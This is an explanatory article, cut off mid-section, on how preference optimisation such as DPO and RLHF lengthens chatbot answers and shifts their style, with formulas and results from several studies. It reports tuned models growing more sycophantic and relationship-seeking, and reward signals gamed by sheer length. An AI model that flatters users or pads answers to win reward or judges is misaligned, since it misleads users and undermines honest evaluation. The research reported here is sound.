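# How preference optimisation changes the length and style of language model text, and how LIWC measures it

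## What is preference optimisation, and what counts as drift?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements of which of two answers to a prompt is better. Developers of chat assistants have used it routinely since about 2023, usually after other kinds of training, and it does much to turn a program that predicts text into one that people like to use. As a side effect, the model often writes longer answers, with more headings and bullet points and a warmer tone, even when its developers wanted only better answers. To attribute such a change to preference optimisation, we need to know what the training does and how the model wrote before it.

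### From text predictor to assistant

A language model begins with pretraining, in which its developers adjust its parameters to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then rambled about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, gave Bush's name and dates in office in two sentences and stopped.

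Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue the same next-token training on them, usually counting only errors in the answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 such prompts, with answers that contractors wrote, for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Tülu 3's developers used about a million examples, mostly text from stronger models. SFT teaches the question-and-answer format, including where an answer should end, so studies of answer length do better to use the SFT model as their baseline than the base model.

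Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers one token at a time, but gives it no information about which of two acceptable answers is better. Preference optimisation supplies that information by comparing whole answers, including examples of what to avoid. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify, so some change in style is part of its purpose.

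### What a preference pair records

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In an invented example, the prompt is "Can I freeze cooked rice?" One answer is "Yes, you can freeze cooked rice." The other is "Yes. Cool it quickly, freeze it in a sealed bag and eat it within a month." A labeller picks the second, presumably because it gives instructions. But the second answer is also nearly three times as long, and the pair doesn't record why the labeller chose it.

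For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Two labellers agreed on a pair about 73% of the time. Many developers have since replaced people with a language model that picks the better answer, and some skip the judging altogether. According to Lambert, the chosen answers in the preference data for Olmo 3, a later model family from the Allen Institute, came from a large model (Qwen 3 32B), and the rejected ones came from a very small model of the same family (Qwen 3 0.6B). This method assumes that the larger model writes better.

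To train on such pairs, one needs a rule that connects choices to quality. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,y)$ is a score for the quality of answer $y$ to that prompt, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

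The rule is a simplification. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A when a different quality decides each comparison. Labellers also differ in taste, and pairwise choices alone do not show which labellers prefer what. A single score $r$ therefore blends their tastes and may fit no individual labeller well.

### Two routes from pairs to a tuned model

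The older route has two steps. Developers first train a reward model, typically a language model altered to output a single score in place of text. They fit it by minimising $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$ over the pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, so that chosen answers come to score higher. Then they train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving away from where it started:

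$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{X}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ under the model in training, whose parameters are $\theta$.
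- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same for the reference model, the model as it stood before preference optimisation.
- $r_\phi$ is the reward model, with parameters $\phi$.
- $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over those prompts and over answers that the model itself writes.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part.
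- $\beta$, a positive number, sets the price of parting.

The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token and maximised the reward with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shorter route, known as DPO. It starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution:

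$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best model $\pi^*$ keeps the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, while $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that scores 0.1 above another gains a factor of about 2.7 on it. Solving the equation for the reward gives

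$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. The probability of a preference now depends on nothing but the two language models. Putting the model in training in place of $\pi^*$ gives every answer an implied score, which is $\beta$ times the change in its log-probability from the reference model:

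$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Fitting these scores to the pairs gives the DPO loss, the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_c,y_r)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_c) - s_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of pairs, and the other symbols are as before. When training begins, the model and the reference model are identical, so every implied score is zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update then raises the implied score of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

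The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Lambert notes that in practice both answers often become less likely, the rejected one more so, and probability may shift to answers that are not in the data. The log-probability of an answer is also a sum over its tokens, which is one way length can unintentionally affect the loss.

### Drift as a difference between checkpoints

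A checkpoint is a saved version of a model. Matched checkpoints are versions of one model from before and after a training step, compared on the same prompts and settings. Length drift is a change in answer length between matched checkpoints that was not an aim of the training. Style drift is the corresponding change in tone, vocabulary, grammar or formatting. For any measure $m$ of an answer, such as its number of words, the change is

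$$\Delta_m = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{after}}(\cdot\mid x)}[m(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{before}}(\cdot\mid x)}[m(y)]\Big]$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{before}}$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{after}}$ are the two checkpoints.

An invented example shows drift in both length and style. Someone asks what to do about a drooping basil plant. Before tuning, the model replies, "It probably needs water. Check the soil, and water it if the top inch is dry." After tuning, it replies, "Oh no, drooping basil is so disheartening, but the good news is that it usually bounces back! Start by pressing a finger into the soil: if the top inch feels dry, give the plant a good drink. If the soil is already damp, let it dry out and move the pot somewhere brighter. You've got this, and I'm happy to help if it doesn't perk up!" The answer has grown from 16 words to 66. The sentence about damp soil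 adds advice, but most of the other new text adds warmth.

A total word count is enough to measure a change in length, but not a change in style. One candidate for measuring style is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), software from psychology that calculates the percentage of a text's words in each of several categories, such as pronouns or words of positive emotion.

Lambert prints two answers from Tülu 3 70B to a question asking what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. The SFT checkpoint gave four plain paragraphs, a little under 300 words. The DPO checkpoint gave more than 500 words, with numbered points, bold labels and separate lists of applications and challenges, though the information was much the same. The developers had used a version of DPO meant to limit length. This is a single prompt, so it illustrates the change but can't be used to estimate its size.

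Whether a change counts as drift depends partly on what the developers intended. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes adjusting the preference data for the Instruct model to encourage concise answers. If that model's answers get shorter at the DPO step, that is the change its developers intended. If a company doesn't publish its aims, outsiders can measure a change but can only guess whether it is drift.

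### Why other comparisons answer other questions

Much of what people say about the style of language models rests on comparing a finished model with human writing, or one company's model with another's. Both comparisons are reasonable, but neither isolates the effect of preference optimisation. A finished model differs from a human writer because of everything that went into making it, and two companies' models differ in their pretraining text and SFT answers as well as their preference data.

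*Not X, but When* (2026) shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The study counted one Mandarin writing habit in answers to the same 1,061 prompts. Human text had 0.94 instances per 10,000 characters, and commercial models offered through an online interface had between 2.4 and 8.7. Twelve open checkpoints, taken before SFT, after SFT and in some cases after DPO, had between 0 and 1.4, with ten below 0.5. The commercial models therefore used the habit more than humans did, while most of the open checkpoints used it less. Neither comparison identifies which training step is responsible.

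A better comparison is between a base model and the finished assistant trained from it. But *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) points out that such endpoints "bundle stages and cannot locate a change". Separating the stages requires intermediate checkpoints, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) notes that most model releases leave these out and that developers often interleave the stages anyway. Some developers in 2026 also use more complex recipes, training a set of specialist models and merging them into one (nine for Kimi K3, according to Lambert), which leaves no single "before" and "after" to compare. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from a few public model families. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several with separate SFT and DPO checkpoints, including OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and Zephyr.

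A before-and-after comparison also depends on the starting model. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, applied DPO to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using preferences pooled from people in many countries, and found that the tuned model became more verbose, more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Meta had already tuned the starting model on preferences, so this before-and-after difference measures the effect of a second round of preference optimisation.

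Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, show a good way to run the comparison, although they studied the variety of answers rather than their length. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from each of 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints. They used the same sampling settings for every checkpoint, including the base model, whose developers recommend a more random setting. Two of the lineages, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order but on different data. DPO removed 23% of the base model's variety of meaning in the Instruct lineage and 4% in the Think lineage. The Think figure was smaller partly because that lineage had already lost most of its variety during SFT.

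The same training method can have different effects depending on its data and the model it starts from. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) notes that comparisons between public checkpoints are observational and do not isolate the effect of one training objective. A difference between an SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint that follows it reflects the whole training step, including the preference pairs. To attribute that difference to the DPO loss itself, one would have to train the same SFT model again on the same pairs with a different loss.

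## How much longer do answers become, and how much of the measured gain is length?

Complaints about "length bias" in tuned models combine three claims that need different evidence: that answers grew, that length raised their scores, and that the extra text was useless. A word count shows whether answers grew. To test whether length raised the scores, researchers have to compare answers of similar length or reward only length. To show that the extra text was useless, they have to leave it out and check whether anything gets worse.

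### How much answers grew

Several teams had already noticed that reinforcement learning on preferences made answers longer, but most treated it as a quirk of the PPO algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, made the first close study. They took SFT versions of Llama 7B, a small open model, and trained them with a reward model and PPO on three sets of preferences:

- WebGPT has about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions.
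- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes decide which answer counts as better.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chat replies. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, one of them under an instruction such as to be unhelpful.

The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The researchers cut answers off at about 256 tokens, so the Stack answers had reached the limit and might otherwise have grown further. DPO on the same data also lengthened answers, but by less, to 164, 248 and 68 tokens.

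Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO could double the length of answers. They tuned Pythia 2.8B, an even smaller open model, on two public sets of human preferences, one of conversations with an assistant and one of short summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (79.6 tokens against 75.7 for the conversations, and 37.9 against 35.2 for the summaries). Yet the tuned models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, often at lengths that were rare in the data. Answers grew most when $\beta$, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, was lowest. In the conversation runs, answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's a tenth of the way through the first pass over the data.

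Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) reported smaller increases, of 10 to 40%, in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. They ran DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference set, starting from three models that had been through SFT only and three finished assistants. The table gives average tokens per answer before and after DPO on two standard sets of prompts, AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts) and MT-Bench (80).

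| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 | Change | MT-Bench | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, SFT only | 220 → 266 | +21% | 170 → 191 | +12% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 452 → 487 | +8% | 326 → 368 | +13% |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT only | 167 → 235 | +41% | 156 → 178 | +14% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 326 → 393 | +21% | 255 → 323 | +27% |
| Qwen2 7B, SFT only | 173 → 204 | +18% | 160 → 181 | +13% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 373 → 437 | +17% | 359 → 321 | −11% |

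Most rows fall roughly within the 10 to 40% range. But Qwen2 7B Instruct's answers became longer on one set of prompts and shorter on the other, so the change in length depends on the prompts even for a single pair of checkpoints.

These are early results on small open models with 2.8 to 13 billion parameters. A newer measurement shows growth at least as large. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models against a recent reward model, with the models' reasoning mode switched off. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the 8-billion-parameter model's answers grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, and the 4-billion-parameter model's answers grew from 1,139 to 2,374. On AlpacaEval, the smaller model's answers grew from 737 tokens to 1,993. Both models were already finished assistants before this training, like the model in the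 PRISM-X study, so the figures show the effect of further tuning.

### Where answers kept their length or got shorter

Preference optimisation often makes answers longer, but far from always. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reports the length of Llama 3 8B's answers to 50 grade-school maths problems. After SFT on 1,000 examples, the answers averaged 426 characters. Preference optimisation on 9,000 more examples raised the average to 446, close to the 457 of the training data. Preference optimisation applied directly to the base model, without SFT, raised the average from 289 characters to 568, and many of those answers rambled. On this task, a little SFT was enough to keep preference optimisation from changing the length much.

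DPO can also make answers both shorter and better. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) compares twelve preference methods on Arena-Hard. DPO cut an SFT model's average answer from 1,254 tokens to 921, while its win rate against a version of GPT-4 rose from 10% to 39%. The SFT model's answers presumably contained a lot of unnecessary text. When DPO was applied to a finished assistant, the average fell from 580 tokens to 533 and the win rate rose from 38% to 54%. From each starting point, ten of the twelve methods shortened answers and two lengthened them.

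The preference data matter as much as the starting model. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness instead of helpfulness, it tended to score longer answers lower, perhaps because a short refusal is often the safest reply, and PPO did not lengthen the answers. They also removed pairs from the Stack data until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. Answers then shrank from 203 tokens to 148, and simulated judges preferred them to the output of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. The same balancing on RLCD reduced the growth in length but didn't stop it.

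*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) trains models to answer multiple-choice questions about texts, using chosen answers that follow a short template and rejected answers that are long and free-form. Ordinary DPO brought answers down to about 15 words. A variant designed to ignore the difference in style produced answers of 200 words at its best checkpoint and 382 at its last, so the choice of loss determined whether answers became shorter or longer. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) describes a way to select pairs whose chosen and rejected answers have comparable lengths, but the tuned model's answers still grew. The paper's suggested explanation is that the set contained too many pairs of long answers. An earlier method, tested for comparison, unintentionally shortened answers.

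Some developers shorten answers on purpose. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that DPO cut the output of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model by 33% on a set of maths problems. This shows that the DPO loss does not force answers to grow, though a deliberate cut does not count as length drift.

### How much of the higher score came from length

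The two scores that matter here are the reward model's score, which training maximises, and the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the tuned model's answer to another model's. The judges in these studies are language models.

Singhal and colleagues looked at the reward first. They sorted the answers from before and after PPO into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards only within each bucket:

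$$G = \sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{before}}\big)$$

Here $b$ is a bucket, $w_b$ is the share of all answers that fall in it, and $\bar r_b$ is the average reward of the answers in it before or after PPO. $G$ is the gain among answers of similar length. Dividing $G$ by the total rise in reward gives the share of the gain that length does not explain, which was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from a shift to longer answers, which the reward model already scored higher.

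The WebGPT figure is less reliable than it looks, because few of the tuned answers were as short as the old ones, which left little to compare in most length buckets. The researchers therefore repeated the run with three times the penalty for diverging from the reference model. WebGPT answers then grew to only 120 tokens, and length still explained all but 15% of the gain. Length explains less of the gain on Stack, partly because answers there were already near the cutoff and had little room to grow.

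The calculation also attributes to length any gain from features that accompany it. If longer answers contained more facts, and the reward model scored them higher for those facts, the calculation would count that gain the same way as a gain from padding.

Next, the researchers threw out the reward model and rewarded the token count alone:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

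Here $\mathrm{len}(y)$ is the number of tokens in answer $y$, and $L$ is a target length (156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD). An answer that hits the target earns a reward of 1, and one of half that length earns 0.5, whatever it contains. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, then chose between each new answer and the SFT model's. The table gives the average answer length in tokens and the win rate over the SFT model. The last row uses the longest of eight answers from the SFT model, with no further training.

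| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| The same without the penalty for leaving the reference model | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

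A reward that ignores content did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of human or automatic preferences. This casts doubt on both the reward models and the use of win rate to test them.

The last row is evidence that the judges did not simply pick the longer answer. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while answers from length-only training averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length must therefore have changed something else as well. The researchers guess that the penalty for moving away from the reference model ruled out repetition and other filler, so the model had to lengthen its answers by adding description. The runs without the penalty fit this guess on WebGPT and RLCD, where answers were longer than with the penalty and won about half the time, but not on Stack.

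Park and colleagues computed the score that DPO implicitly assigns to each answer, both in the training pairs and in the tuned models' own output. The score had little or no relation to length in the training pairs, but length accounted for 30 to 46% of its variation in the models' own answers. They argue that the training pairs constrain the score only at the lengths they contain, and that beyond those lengths the score keeps rising with length because no example corrects it. The correlations are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

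Length does not explain every gain. AlpacaEval 2 reports a length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised this rate for all six models, but only by 0.1 to 4.2 percentage points. Ettinger and colleagues, who wanted concise answers from their Olmo 3 Instruct models, report a much larger rise for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, from 42% after SFT to 70% after DPO. The model's score on a set of maths problems also rose, from 74% to 87%. A program can check the answers to maths problems, so a judge's preference for long answers can't have produced that gain, though longer working may have helped the model reach the right result.

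### Was the extra length any use?

A word count can't show whether a longer answer is better, as two before-and-after examples from Singhal and colleagues illustrate. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model gave one 29-word sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, the answer was about 175 words long. It suggested that some people may simply choose to stay in one position, and said adults can "remain upright while sleeping". Asked which mixture a strong magnet will separate, the SFT model picked paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then spent most of a long paragraph on the other options. Its answer is better than the SFT model's, but would improve further if most of the text were cut.

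A fairer test is to retrain the same model while restraining length and see how much its score falls. Li and colleagues did this by scaling down the reward for answers that were long compared with others to the same prompt. On Arena-Hard, their 8-billion-parameter model then averaged 1,178 tokens, almost exactly its starting length, and scored 92.8. With ordinary training it averaged 2,343 tokens and scored 90.6. The smaller model scored 85.9 with restrained training and 85.8 with ordinary training, averaging 1,377 and 2,374 tokens respectively. The extra thousand or so tokens per answer raised neither model's score. On AlpacaEval, ordinary training even lowered the smaller model's score, from 40.1 to 33.9, while its answers grew to 2.7 times their old length. Park and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also trained models with length-restrained versions of DPO, and in most of their comparisons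 the shorter answers did as well or better.

This is the best evidence that much of the added length is unnecessary. But it depends on language models' judgments, and some readers might want the background that the longer answers provide.

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, avoid part of the problem by choosing prompts for which a short answer is plainly enough. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 of them in three categories: 60 empty or unclear messages, such as "help" or a row of dots, 126 factual questions with one short answer, and 118 requests for a single line of code. For each prompt the researchers wrote the shortest reply that they still judged correct, clear and sufficient. Needless length is whatever a chatbot adds to that, in characters:

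$$\mathrm{YapScore}_i = \max(0,\; L_i - B_i)$$

$L_i$ is the length in characters of the chatbot's reply to prompt $i$, excluding formatting marks and hidden reasoning, and $B_i$ is the length of the minimal reply. For "Who wrote 1984?" the minimal reply is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. A chatbot that replied "George Orwell wrote 1984." would use 25 characters and score 12. A model's overall score, its YapIndex, is the average of its median scores in the three categories.

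The researchers tested 76 chatbots available around the end of 2025, counting some models twice, once with reasoning and once without. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the wordiest, with a YapIndex of 1,427 characters. GLM-4.6 (931) and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite (896) followed, but the margin of error for GLM-4.5 is nearly 500 characters, so the order of the wordiest models is uncertain. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, was the most concise at 23. GPT-5.2 scored 87, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 97 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 540. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. Wordiness can also vary by category within a single model. GPT-5 typically added 8.5 characters to a factual answer and 272.5 to its reply to an unclear message.

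YapBench supports the claim that chatbots add unnecessary text, at least on simple requests and by the benchmark's own standard for a sufficient answer. It did not measure whether users minded the extra text.

The comparison also can't identify the training step responsible, because it covers only finished models. A later Z.ai model, GLM-4.7, scored 66, the fourth-best result on the list. The company removed almost all of the excess between GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7, but it could have done so with different SFT answers, different preference data, a length penalty or something else. Borisov and colleagues suspect preference training, and the experiments on matched checkpoints make that plausible. This would be easy to check for at least one model on the list, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, which scored 269. The OLMo 2 family has public SFT and DPO checkpoints, so anyone could run the same 304 prompts on both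 and see how much of the excess was there before preference optimisation.

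## Which lengths and tones do people reward?

Most of the win rates in these experiments came from language models acting as judges. But preference optimisation started from people's choices, and to learn what people reward, researchers have to show them answers without revealing which model wrote them. In PRISM-X, the most thorough recent attempt, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier.

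### People judge models trained on their own ratings

The earlier ratings form a public dataset called PRISM. In late 2023, 1,500 people wrote prompts, saw answers from up to four of 21 language models, and rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The organisers had told the models to keep their answers under 50 words, so that length would influence the ratings less and participants would tire less. For PRISM-X, the researchers compared four models:

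- The starting model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no further training.
- The pooled model was the starting model after DPO on the whole group's preferences.
- The personalised model went through a variant of DPO that also learned a short numerical code for each participant, which took up the space of ten tokens in front of the prompt.
- The prompted model had no further training either, but its instructions included a description of the participant. Some participants got a larger version of Llama here, with 70 billion parameters.

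Each participant completed four rounds, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they typed one prompt, saw four unlabelled answers in random positions and picked the best. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

People picked the personalised model's opening answer 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the starting model's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. The models picked more often generally wrote longer opening answers, averaging about 355 characters for the two tuned models (personalised and pooled), 306 for the starting model and 262 for the prompted model.

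To separate the two, the researchers controlled for length as AlpacaEval 2 does, by adding it to the regression that estimates each model's advantage. The table compares each model with the starting model, before and after length control. Odds of 1.31 mean that people picked the model 1.31 times as often as the starting model.

| Model | Odds of winning the opening choice | Odds of ranking first after the conversation | Difference in rating (points) |
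|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.31 → 1.02 | 1.60 → 1.19 | +4.3 → +2.5 |
| Personalised | 1.46 → 1.14 | 1.70 → 1.19 | +5.8 → +3.3 |
| Prompted | 0.80 → 0.98 | 0.80 → 1.00 | −3.6 → −2.0 |

In the opening choice, controlling for length removes almost all of the pooled model's advantage and leaves the personalised model with a small one. Length also explains most of the prompted model's poor result. The other two columns are harder to interpret because people may talk longer to a model they already like, which would make conversation length partly a result of the preference.

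In a separate calculation that also held four style traits constant, each extra 100 characters in the opening answer multiplied its odds of winning by 1.57. If two answers were alike except that one was 100 characters longer, the longer one would win about 61% of the time. The tuned models' answers were only about 49 characters longer than the starting model's, but at this rate that would multiply the odds by 1.25, which is most of the pooled model's 1.31.

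DPO lengthened the answers even though the training data came from models told to write fewer than 50 words. The opening answers in PRISM-X were still short on average, since 355 characters is only about 60 words. An extra 100 characters is a lot for an answer that short, so the 1.57 figure can't be applied to page-long answers.

### Which traits people rewarded at equal length

The four traits were sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), relationship-seeking (acting as a friend rather than a tool), specificity (concrete detail that suits the user's situation) and opinionatedness (taking clear positions). An LLM grader, GPT-5.4 with a written rubric, scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on each trait. Its scores agreed closely when the researchers had it score 50 conversations three times, though people might not see the same traits in the same text.

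The table shows how much higher the two tuned models scored than the other two, and how many rating points were associated with a one-point increase in each trait, with length and the other traits held constant.

| Trait | Difference after tuning | Rating points per point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.3 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.1 |
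| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | +0.1 (could be zero) |

Multiplying the columns gives a rough estimate of the rating gain associated with each change, about 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. Relationship-seeking grew the most but had the smallest associated gain, so the size of a change in style is a poor guide to how much people reward it. In the opening choice, specificity and sycophancy had clear effects at equal length, but relationship-seeking did not. The researchers did not vary the traits independently, so something correlated with them could explain part of these associations.

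Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the models. Length affected its rankings about as much as it affected people's, which is somewhat reassuring about the language-model judges in earlier experiments. But it was much less reliable in other ways. When it held the conversations itself, it ranked the model in the first position best 45% of the time and the model in the last position best only 7% of the time, though the order was random.

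### Length compared with accuracy and other qualities

PRISM-X measured preferences after training, while the original PRISM ratings can show what the training data already rewarded. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of those ratings from 1,396 people. They compared each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, and controlled for the model that wrote it and its position on the screen. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. The corresponding figure was 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt and 1.9 for lists and headings, while refusals and disclaimers lowered the score by 2.1 points. Cautious phrases made almost no difference.

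Before seeing any answers, the participants rated how important seven qualities were to them, including factual content, helpfulness and safety. Length and four other features that the survey did not ask about explained at least as much of the variation in ratings of the answers as text-based measures of the seven qualities did.

Chen and colleagues had to estimate each quality from the text alone. They approximated "factual and informative" by counting numbers and capitalised words per hundred words, so a false answer can score well. Their results therefore don't show that people care more about length than about facts.

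Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, measured accuracy more directly. They used about 115,000 votes from Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A language model, GLM 5.2, scored every answer for accuracy from 0 to 10. The researchers then estimated how accuracy, length, formatting and tone each affect the vote. For a typical user and prompt, an answer has the following chance of beating another that is alike in every other respect:

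- 73% if its accuracy score is 7 and the other's is 3.
- 60% if it is one standard deviation longer.
- 57% if its accuracy score is 10 and the other's is 7.
- 54% if it contains a table and the other doesn't.

A large difference in accuracy therefore matters more than length, but length matters slightly more than the last three points of accuracy. Answers in this dataset averaged 800 tokens, so the preference for longer text also holds for answers much longer than the short ones in PRISM.

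### How far tastes differ

An average can hide opposite tastes. Fradkin and colleagues assumed that users' tastes for a feature follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. When the average user likes the feature, the share of users who dislike it is

$$\text{share} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For emoji, $\mu$ was 0.10 and $s$ was 0.99, so 46% of users dislike them even though the average user likes them a little. The same calculation gives 42% who would rather do without tables, but only 9% who prefer shorter answers. The taste for length also depends on the request. On some kinds of prompt, the chance that the longer answer wins rises from 60% to 66%.

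Positive tone hardly affected the votes, and the estimated tastes for positive and negative tone barely varied between users. The second result is weak because only 2% of answers had a negative tone, the margins of error were wide, and in tests on simulated data the method sometimes estimated small differences between users as close to zero. The votes also weren't linked to individuals, so some of what looks like variation between users may be the same person wanting different things at different times.

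The PRISM data link ratings to individuals and include the comments each person wrote after each conversation. Chen and colleagues found at least one request for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants, and at least one for shorter answers from 7%. Their search rules caught only explicit requests and missed most of the others. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, so at least some people rate answers in line with the preferences they state.

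Participants also differed in how much weight they gave length, with an average of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17. If those weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers. This matches the Arena estimate, although the two datasets have different users and answers of very different lengths. About six conversations per person were too few to show reliably which participants preferred shorter answers.

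### Differences between datasets

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compared what several preference datasets reward. For each pair of answers, a language model decided which one showed more of a trait, such as verbosity or politeness. The researchers then checked how often the human judge had picked that answer, and summarised the result as

$$\text{strength} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \times \text{relevance}.$$

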